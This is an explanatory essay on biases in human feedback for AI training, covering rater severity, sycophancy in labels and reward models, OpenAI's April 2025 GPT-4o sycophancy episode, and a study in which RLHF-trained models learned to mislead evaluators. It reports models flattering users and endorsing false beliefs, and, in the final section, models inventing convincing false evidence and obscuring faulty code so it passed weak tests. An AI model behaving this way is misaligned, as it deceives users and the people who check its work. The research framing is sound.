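All of this is derived from a model of supervisors, and there are good reasons to doubt that it describes labelers. A labeler has little sympathy for an AI model, so underrating an answer may not bother her more than overrating it. Even if it does, the margins affect her choice only if she rates each answer separately before comparing them. If she just wants to pick the better answer, she should choose the one whose quality she estimates to be higher. Kusterer and Sliwka found no significant effect of better evidence on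 average ratings, although their experiment was too small to rule one out.

Golman and Bhatia mention that a manager who minds overrating more than underrating would instead deflate ratings. A labeler who screens answers for danger might feel this way, since approving a harmful answer is worse than rejecting a safe one. She would subtract a margin from her scores, and answers that are hard to check would lose points on average.

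### Marks, clicks and pass/fail labels

Some human feedback rates answers individually instead of comparing them. Labelers may score each answer, users click a thumbs-up button, and some projects ask only whether an answer is acceptable. In all these formats, a person's leniency directly raises the ratings they give.

As with supervisors, leniency does the most harm when raters differ in it and judge different work. Suppose model X's answers deserve an average of 4.5 out of 7 and model Y's deserve 5. If a labeler who adds a point rates all of X's answers and one who subtracts a point rates all of Y's, X gets 5.5 and Y gets 4. Similarly, if generous users mostly asked for recipes and strict ones mostly asked about tax law, their clicks could lead the developer to conclude that the model was better at cooking even if it wasn't.

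A pass mark can magnify small differences in severity. Under a logistic model like Bradley-Terry, an answer exactly at the pass mark passes half the time with an average labeler, 73% of the time with one who is one unit more lenient, and 27% of the time with one who is one unit stricter. A labeler's overall severity may not reveal the problem, because someone who is average overall can be unusually strict at the pass mark. The conference paper *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* used simulations and real data to examine raters whose severity varied along the scale, and found that this variation affected both the distribution of scores and who passed.

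Scores for AI outputs also bunch together, much as employee ratings do. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzed scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles for an OpenAI project. They scored each summary from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most raters rarely gave low scores and tended to give 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. As with employees, the summaries may have been good, or the raters may have been unable to tell them apart. Three raters didn't share the pattern, which suggests that the high scores came at least partly from habit.

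Bunching makes agreement between raters look better than it is. When two people rated the same summary's accuracy, they gave identical scores in 68.5% of cases. But two raters who each gave 7s to a random 80% of summaries would agree on a 7 in 64% of cases. Weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.50 for accuracy and only 0.31 for coherence.

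A developer can convert marks into comparisons by checking which answer got the higher mark, but bunched marks produce many ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested AI evaluators on pairs of research ideas and found that evaluators limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40 to 60% of pairs. Reward models that produce decimal scores tied far less often. Converting marks removes a labeler's leniency only if the same person marked both answers.

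### Separating the rater from the work

If raters score some of the same answers, a developer can estimate how severe each rater is. Suppose Ana gives answer 1 a 6 and answer 2 a 5, while Ben gives answer 2 a 3 and answer 3 a 4. Answer 3's raw mark is two points below answer 1's. But Ben was two points harsher than Ana on the answer they both rated, and adding two points to his marks makes answers 1 and 3 equal. If they had rated no answer in common, the developer couldn't tell whether Ben was stricter or had rated worse answers.

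One shared answer is weak evidence, since Ben may simply have misread it. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989 for tests that people grade by judgment, uses all the overlaps at once. It describes how likely a rater is to give the score *k* rather than the next lower one:

log(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold*ₖ*

"Difficulty" is how hard it is to score well on a criterion, such as coherence. "Severity" is how strict the rater is, and the "threshold" is how hard it is to move up to score *k* from the score below. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. A rater who is stricter by one unit gives the 6 only 27% of the time.

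The Rasch model uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. If one rater scores two summaries on the same criterion, subtracting one equation from the other removes the rater's severity, just as *c* canceled in the comparison. The Rasch model therefore lets a developer correct for severity in marks too, as long as the raters overlap enough in what they mark.

It can also detect centrality if each rater has separate thresholds. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale needs a much better summary before moving from 6 to 7, and a much worse one before dropping from 2 to 1, so the thresholds are far apart. In the OpenAI data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish identified three raters who were mostly lenient and three who were mostly severe, one of whom also showed strong signs of centrality.

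Correcting for these differences changed which summarization systems looked best. By average raw score, a system trained on human-written summaries of the same news source came second, ahead of the best system trained with human feedback. Adjusting for differences between the criteria, but not between the raters, reversed that order, and adjusting for the raters as well changed the ranking further. However, many summaries had only one rater, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit a separate model for each system because a joint model didn't work. The adjusted scores of different systems may therefore not be on the same scale.

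Larger projects can plan for overlap. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes how the corpus's creators based the scale on 70 comments that each had more than 200 ratings. The analysis also showed that some response options didn't work. People didn't use the five answers to a question about genocide in a consistent order of seriousness, so the creators merged them into two.

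The Rasch model leaves three problems unsolved:

- It measures severity only relative to the other raters, so it can't detect leniency that they all share.
- It doesn't remove noise. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to the marks that eight people gave 1,600 news summaries. After allowing for the raters and criteria, the marks still typically missed the model's predictions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.
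- The usual versions assume that a rater is equally severe toward everyone, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. A supervisor who was strict with most people and generous to three friends would just look a little less strict.

Analysts can add terms to a statistical model for particular kinds of favoritism, but they have to know which kinds to look for. A rater's severity can also drift over time, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring it. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a labeler usually judges both answers in the same mood.

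### Ties and strength of preference

A forced choice works like a forced distribution for a team of two, since one answer must win even if both are equally good. If labelers then choose at random, the errors even out over many labels. But if they settle close calls by some feature they like, a slight preference can decide the result. A bonus of 0.5 units gives one of two equally good answers a 62% chance of winning. When the other answer is better by three units, the same bonus lowers the better answer's chance only from 95% to 92%.

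Some projects therefore let people declare a tie. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two AI models, ties are most common when the models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among such pairs. Across all the pairs it examined, the tie rate tended to be lower when the winner's margin was larger (a correlation of −0.575).

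Analysts often discard ties, which exaggerates the winner's lead. If 44 users prefer model X, 36 prefer model Y and 20 call it a tie, X wins 55% of the remaining votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives X 54%. Discarding ties also gives more influence to labelers who rarely call one. A labeler with a strong centrality bias might call most pairs equal and contribute almost nothing to the result.

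Reward models can use ties instead of discarding them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions two extensions of pairwise comparison that allow ties, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). In Rao and Kupper's version, an answer wins only if it beats the other by more than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, equally good answers tie 24% of the time, while answers three units apart tie about 5% of the time, so the frequency of ties helps show how close the answers are.

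An ordinary comparison also doesn't record how strongly the labeler prefers the winner. A reward model can estimate this from how often an answer wins, but only if the training data includes many choices between the same or similar answers. In the MultiPref dataset, labelers also marked whether their preference was clear or slight. Leniency still cancels out, but centrality can return, since some labelers may mark "slight" for a preference that others would mark "clear".

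*ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to test whether information about preference strength improves a reward model. Treating agreement between labelers as a sign of a strong preference raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the plain Bradley-Terry method. Response time was not a useful guide to strength, perhaps because labelers also had to explain their choices and answer other questions.

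Comparisons also need to overlap. If labelers compare answer A only with B and C only with D, their labels don't show how A compares with C. Reward models can partly fill such gaps by recognizing similar answers, but only if their training data resembles the new comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) took reward models trained on different public datasets and tested them on comparisons from another, UltraFeedback. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF learned fairly large score gaps, but their data had little connection to the test comparisons, and they did worse than a model trained on a third dataset, SHP.

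Switching from marks to comparisons may also change what people prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 study of preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they value each separately. Leniency or severity alone doesn't explain these reversals, and no correction for severity would make the two kinds of label agree.

People's sense of which item is worse may be steadier than the numbers they assign. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, the same person scored two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. For pairs in which Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful, people scored that prompt more than 15 points below the other in only 7.9% of cases. The two figures come from different prompts, and a real difference in harm makes a reversal less likely. A direct test would have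 the same people score and compare the same items.

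## Do labelers favor agreement, flattery and their own opinions?

A supervisor who dislikes giving bad news spares the subordinate by raising the rating. A labeler rates an AI model's answers, but bad news in those answers might upset the user. Suppose a user writes that her business plan is ready for investors. One answer agrees, and another points out that the company will run out of cash by June. A labeler who wants to spare the user will choose the first answer, which rewards the model for withholding the warning.

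This makes the labeler more like a boss who rewards yes men than a kind supervisor. The resemblance is closest when a user rates answers to her own questions. Like the boss in Prendergast's model, she often has only her own opinion to check an answer against, so she can reward agreement even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. If she asks about a plan she is confident in, an answer that criticizes it will look wrong to her.

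AI researchers worry that such labels produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong.

### Agreement in a set of real labels

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether labelers favored agreement in the helpfulness data from Anthropic's 2022 project. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written, or closer to the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which answer the labeler had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, which is about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

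Other things being equal, labelers were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. In the previous section's formula, that is a bonus *b* of at most 0.24, which a quality lead of a quarter of a unit would cancel. Labelers also favored truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without some of the data or features, agreement with the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, but an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

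Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The analysis controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it, and agreeable answers may also have been better in ways the 23 features didn't cover.

Sycophantic models are even weaker evidence of biased labels, because models can learn sycophancy from other sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models with only the first stage of training rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but that all the later versions tested did so.

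### Choosing between a correction and a convincing error

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use only ten percent of their brains. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed and one that explained why the user was wrong. Five workers judged each pair without internet access.

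They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeing answer didn't flatter them, and those who chose it may simply have believed it. The agreeing answer was unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 of them for each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best.

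The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had similar difficulty. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. It also scored the agreeing answer above a brief correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement, because the agreeing answer was also more detailed than the correction.

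### How users rate assistants that agree with them

More recent experiments asked people to rate advice about their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three of them, with 2,405 participants in the United States, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a critical chatbot. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

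The table shows how the ratings of people who received agreement differed from those of people who received criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
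| Own conflict | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants considered the agreeing replies better, even though these replies made them less willing to apologize or change. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to consult it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they apparently didn't think they were choosing comfort over accuracy.

The experiments can't show whether people like agreement or dislike criticism. Neutral replies might have separated these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted them as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a labeler who sees both side by side may notice that one is flattering the user.

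Prism Agenda's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), a Korean article whose title means "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them", describes a similar experiment by Hall and Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular chatbot. Those who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

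The wording of the question could therefore change a preference label. A user who would rather talk to the validating chatbot again might still say that the challenging one taught her more. With a thumbs-up button, it's unclear which of these judgments is being measured.

### What people like and what reward models exaggerate

A reward model can also favor a feature more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) examined this for five features: extra length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible. Rewriting can itself alter an answer's style, so they compared each rewritten answer with a second rewrite that removed the feature again, rather than with the original.

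For each feature, human labelers judged 100 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair, and the majority decided the preferred answer. Four reward models then scored the same pairs. On average across the five features, the reward models gave the higher score to the answer the majority had not chosen on 39.4% of pairs.

That figure is not a general error rate, because the two answers in each pair had nearly the same content and many of the choices were close. A majority of three people is also a noisy standard. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing the answer that most people would prefer, a majority of three would choose it 78% of the time. Even a reward model that always predicted that answer would then disagree with the recorded majority on 22% of pairs.

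The results behind the average also vary widely from feature to feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. This brought the models closer to people's judgments on some features but not others.

| Feature | Disagreement with the human majority | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 12.6% | +4.7 points |
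| Sycophancy | 40.6% | +3.8 points |
| Length | Under 44% | −3.4 points |
| Jargon | Over 50% | −17.1 points |
| Vagueness | Over 50% | −22.8 points |

On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They chose responses with these features much more often than people did, and training them to avoid the features helped. But people chose list formatting about as often as the reward models did, so training against it made the models less accurate at predicting people's preferences.

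Sycophancy is the most surprising case. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the two often disagreed about individual pairs. AI graders chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, but the added flattery could be crude. An example from the paper begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People may dislike obvious flattery and still prefer an answer that subtly agrees with their view.

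To find the source of the reward models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from their training data. When only one answer used list formatting, labelers preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. These imbalances could teach a reward model to favor both features. But people favored jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where it was the main difference between the answers, than in the training data. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because they also had more expertise or detail. If so, the labelers did not favor jargon itself, and the reward models learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied better answers.

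Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with winning when people judged (−0.12) and clearly positively when a reward model did (+0.36). The reward models therefore did more than copy the labelers' preferences in these pairs.

### Are length and formatting favoritism or a shortcut?

By the definition used for supervisors, a labeler shows favoritism if she prefers the longer of two equally good answers because she likes length. But if she prefers it because longer answers are usually more thorough and she hasn't had time to check this one, she is using length as evidence of quality, much as a supervisor might assume that an employee who stays late gets more done.

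Suppose that in a labeler's experience the longer answer is better 65% of the time. She now compares two answers, and the shorter one seems better. If she has read them carefully enough to be right 80% of the time, she should conclude that the shorter one has a 68% chance of being better and choose it. If she has only skimmed them and her impression is right 55% of the time, she should conclude that the longer one has a 60% chance of being better and choose that. The second choice is a reasonable guess, but it gives the company no information beyond which answer is longer.

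More time, better-informed labelers or access to sources should reduce the use of length as a shortcut, because labelers would have better evidence. These remedies would not change a real liking for long answers. An experiment could give some people one minute and others ten to judge the same pairs, and check whether the longer answer's advantage shrinks with more time.

The labelers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* probably relied on shortcuts less than most labelers do. For the four features other than vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 99%, paid them the equivalent of $15 an hour and required a written reason for each choice. Labelers who have too little time for each task may rely on length and formatting much more.

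A preference for formatting may not be a bias. If people find a numbered list easier to follow, the list makes the answer better for them, and a developer who wants readable answers should reward it. The preference becomes a problem when labelers reward an answer for looking organized when it needed a connected argument. The developer has to decide what counts as a good answer before anyone can say that labelers are misjudging it.

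### Is it support or shared belief?

Labelers can also use agreement as a shortcut for judging correctness, since an answer that matches what they already believe looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. Their other explanation is that an answer agreeing with the user feels more supportive or saves the user from embarrassment, which could appeal to a labeler who doesn't share the user's belief.

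The two explanations lead to different predictions when someone other than the user does the labeling. Suppose a user states a misconception, and a labeler would be indifferent between agreeing and correcting answers if one of them didn't get a bonus of 1 unit. If the bonus goes to the more supportive answer, labelers choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, whether or not they share the misconception. If it goes to the answer that matches the labeler's own belief, that rate depends on how many labelers share the misconception.

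| Reason for the bonus | User labels her own prompt | Someone else labels, 30% share the misconception | Someone else labels, 80% share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer feels supportive | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| The answer matches the labeler's belief | 73% | 41% | 64% |

Independent labelers who favor answers that match their own opinions therefore penalize rare misconceptions and reward common ones. When users label their own prompts, the same bias favors every misconception, because the labeler always shares the belief in the prompt. Including users from both sides of an issue doesn't help. If supporters and opponents of rent control each reward answers that share their view, the reward model can learn from both groups to favor agreement with the user.

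For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from a prompt's author produce more sycophantic reward models and AI models than labels from someone else. They don't test this.

The labelers in Anthropic's 2022 project chatted with the model and chose between replies to their own messages, and they slightly favored agreement. The people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* judged answers to questions they hadn't written, and showed no overall preference for sycophancy. This difference fits the conjecture, but it could also come from the answers, which were very different in the two projects.

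The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the opposite. Agreement raised the rated quality of advice less among people discussing their own conflicts (0.46 points) than among people imagining someone else's (0.64 and 0.90). But the people imagining a conflict were asked to take the user's perspective, so they weren't independent judges. The conflicts also differed. Outsiders had judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined ones, while for the real ones, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they asked for ambiguous conflicts so that participants could change their minds. A chatbot may also be able to criticize more tactfully over eight turns, as in the discussions of real conflicts, than in a single reply.

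A proper test would have users write prompts that state their beliefs, then give those users and randomly chosen strangers the same pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. The strangers should say beforehand whether they share the belief. If strangers who share it choose the agreeing answer as often as the users do, a preference for answers that match their own beliefs is enough to explain the users' choices. If the users choose it more often, being agreed with must have some appeal of its own. The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's labels and compare how the models score new answers.

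Shapira and colleagues show that whether a reward model favors agreement depends on the average log-odds of labelers choosing the agreeing answer, not just on how often they choose it. The log-odds are the score lead needed to explain each win rate. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09) because one near-certain rejection outweighs nine mild preferences. The reward model would therefore give correcting answers a slightly higher score on average.

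### Does knowing who wrote an answer change its rating?

In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system. An AI system had written all the replies, and the wording was identical. People who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher on the seven-point scale, a large effect compared with the 0.90 points a reply gained by agreeing. They also trusted the writer's integrity more and were more willing to ask the same source again.

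This could be favoritism toward people, or another shortcut, since someone who can't tell whether advice is good may reasonably consider who gave it. In this case, though, the advice was the same. The label affected only what participants thought of the reply and its source. It made no significant difference to how much agreement increased their belief that they were right, so distrusting AI did not protect them from its flattery.

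A general dislike of AI advice cancels out when labelers know that AI models wrote both answers. It would not cancel out if a developer included answers by human experts and told labelers who wrote each one. Labelers might also favor a company or model they recognize. Hiding the source mostly solves this problem, but labelers who think they can recognize AI writing may still act on their guesses.

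## What does a model trained on biased labels learn?

The labelers in Sharma and colleagues' data favored agreement only modestly. A model trained on such labels can still end up agreeing much more often than before, because training reinforces the same preference on every prompt and the developer decides how strongly to optimize for the labels. The model may also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and supply it.

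### How agreement spreads

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias from the labels to the trained model. When a user states a false belief, the model can agree with it or correct it.

1. Labelers compare pairs of answers. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can make agreement itself score higher or lower.
2. If labelers lean toward agreement in the mixed pairs, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score.
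3. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*β* × score) before rescaling, where *β* is the training pressure.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has the same score and every correcting answer has another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(*β* × gap)

The gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score. A model that agrees 30% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.43 to 1. With a gap of 1 and *β* at 1, training multiplies those odds by 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and stronger pressure.

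| Agreement before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

Confidence in the right answer therefore protects a model, because few of its answers agree with a mistaken user and training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the model is confident regardless of what the user believes. The last column shows that this protection is limited, since enough pressure can make even a rare answer common. The model also needs to stay confident when the user disagrees. If it answers a neutral question correctly 99% of the time but agrees with 30% of users who state the opposite belief, the relevant starting rate for amplification is 30%.

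The bias in Sharma and colleagues' data amounts to a gap of at most about 0.24. By the same formula, if the answers were otherwise equally good, a gap of that size would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 35% at *β* = 1 and about 59% at *β* = 5. But labelers also favored truthful answers, and corrections of false beliefs are usually more truthful. The total gap could easily be negative, and the same training would then make the model less sycophantic.

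### When the average score misleads

Real scores vary within each group of answers. Under light optimization pressure, the difference between the two groups' average scores determines whether agreement becomes more common. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers matter most because the exponential function magnifies their lead.

Suppose every correcting answer scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0, but 5% are unusually persuasive and score 3, so agreeing answers average 0.15. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at *β* = 1 lowers that to 24%, but stronger training at *β* = 2 raises it to 55%. A developer who tested the model after light training would see sycophancy falling and might not expect more of the same training to increase it.

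Scores can also fail to reflect labelers' preferences if those preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences. When one answer in a pair agrees and the other doesn't, labelers favor the one that agrees, by 0.32 in average log-odds, but the best-fitting scores are slightly lower for agreeing answers (−0.07).

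A lean toward agreement still guarantees a positive gap if it is large compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose the true and predicted win rates in mixed pairs all lie between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, the gap must then be positive if the agreeing answer's average log-odds of winning are above 0.125, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

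### Do reward models favor agreement in practice?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

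On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model within that range did not solve the problem. Companies often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

These figures also mean that correction scored higher on most prompts. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how many prompts favor agreement, how large the score gaps are, and how often the model already agrees on each prompt.

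Part of the measured gap may come from style. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, and an instruction to support the user may produce a warmer and more assertive answer than an instruction to check the facts. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One was a question about the model's favorite color that suggested blue, and agreeing with that suggestion is not a factual error.

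Their second test checked whether the gap predicts what happens when answers are selected for high reward scores. Instead of retraining a model, they had it produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-*N*. If a model agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing answer above every correction, the best of four answers will agree 76% of the time, because a correction is chosen only when all four answers are corrections.

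Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. This is partly expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers that other models had written on request, so the test shows that a score gap measured on artificial answers can predict whether selection makes agreement more or less common among a model's ordinary answers.

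Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after RLHF and found that it was more sycophantic afterward. That is only one pair of models, and Yang and colleagues found an increase in sycophancy in fewer than half of their comparisons. The theory predicts such mixed results if some reward models give higher scores to agreement and others to correction.

### A penalty for agreement

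If training increases agreement because agreeing answers score too high, a developer can subtract a penalty from their scores. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In the simple case, it equals the gap in scores. With a gap of 1 and a penalty of 1, the model that started at 30% agreement stays at 30%, however strongly the developer trains it on the scores. They also prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model the least.

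The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so the model keeps whatever sycophancy it already had. This is a serious limit if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. A developer could choose a larger penalty, but that would change the model more than the calculation requires.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average, though it will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

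The penalty's weak point is the detector that decides which answers agree, because an answer can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favor. Suppose a model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in five. With a gap of 1, a penalty of 1 and *β* at 2, agreement rises to 49%, compared with 76% without a penalty. But the agreeing answers that the detector misses grow from 6% of all answers to 32%, so the penalty has partly taught the model to agree more subtly.

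The detector also has to identify when the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the model for confirming correct beliefs. On questions with known answers, a developer could avoid this problem by rewarding correctness directly. The penalty would be most useful on questions without known answers, where the detector would be least reliable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

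OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that this probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

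Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse the direction of training even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 lower for agreeing with false beliefs than for correcting them, while the reward from users' clicks is 1 higher. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the total reward for agreement is 0.2 lower than for correction, and training at *β* = 4 reduces agreement from 30% to 16%. If clicks have 50% of the weight, the total reward for agreement is 0.25 higher, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

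Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a test based on their clicks. A company would have similar trouble detecting leniency if it judged its appraisal system by asking employees whether they liked their ratings. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by a different standard.

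OpenAI later described the release as the wrong decision. It promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials looked good. In its first statement, which a post on its community forum quotes (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025)), it had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". That explanation fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred advice that did them little good.

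*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered any use of thumbs-up data in training risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, because a user may click thumbs-down when an answer contains an error or when it points out the user's own mistake, and the click alone doesn't show which.

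The episode is the clearest case of approval clicks contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own early account, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes.

### More convincing without being more correct

When an evaluator can't check an answer, a model can please them by agreeing with them or by making a wrong answer harder to recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training encourages the latter, using small models from 2023 that are now far out of date.

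In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

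| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, but the share of work that was correct barely rose. The evaluators did not become less careful, as they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

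The trained models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were more tangled, which made errors harder to find by reading the code, so evaluators relied more on running a few simple tests. The programs often passed those tests and failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

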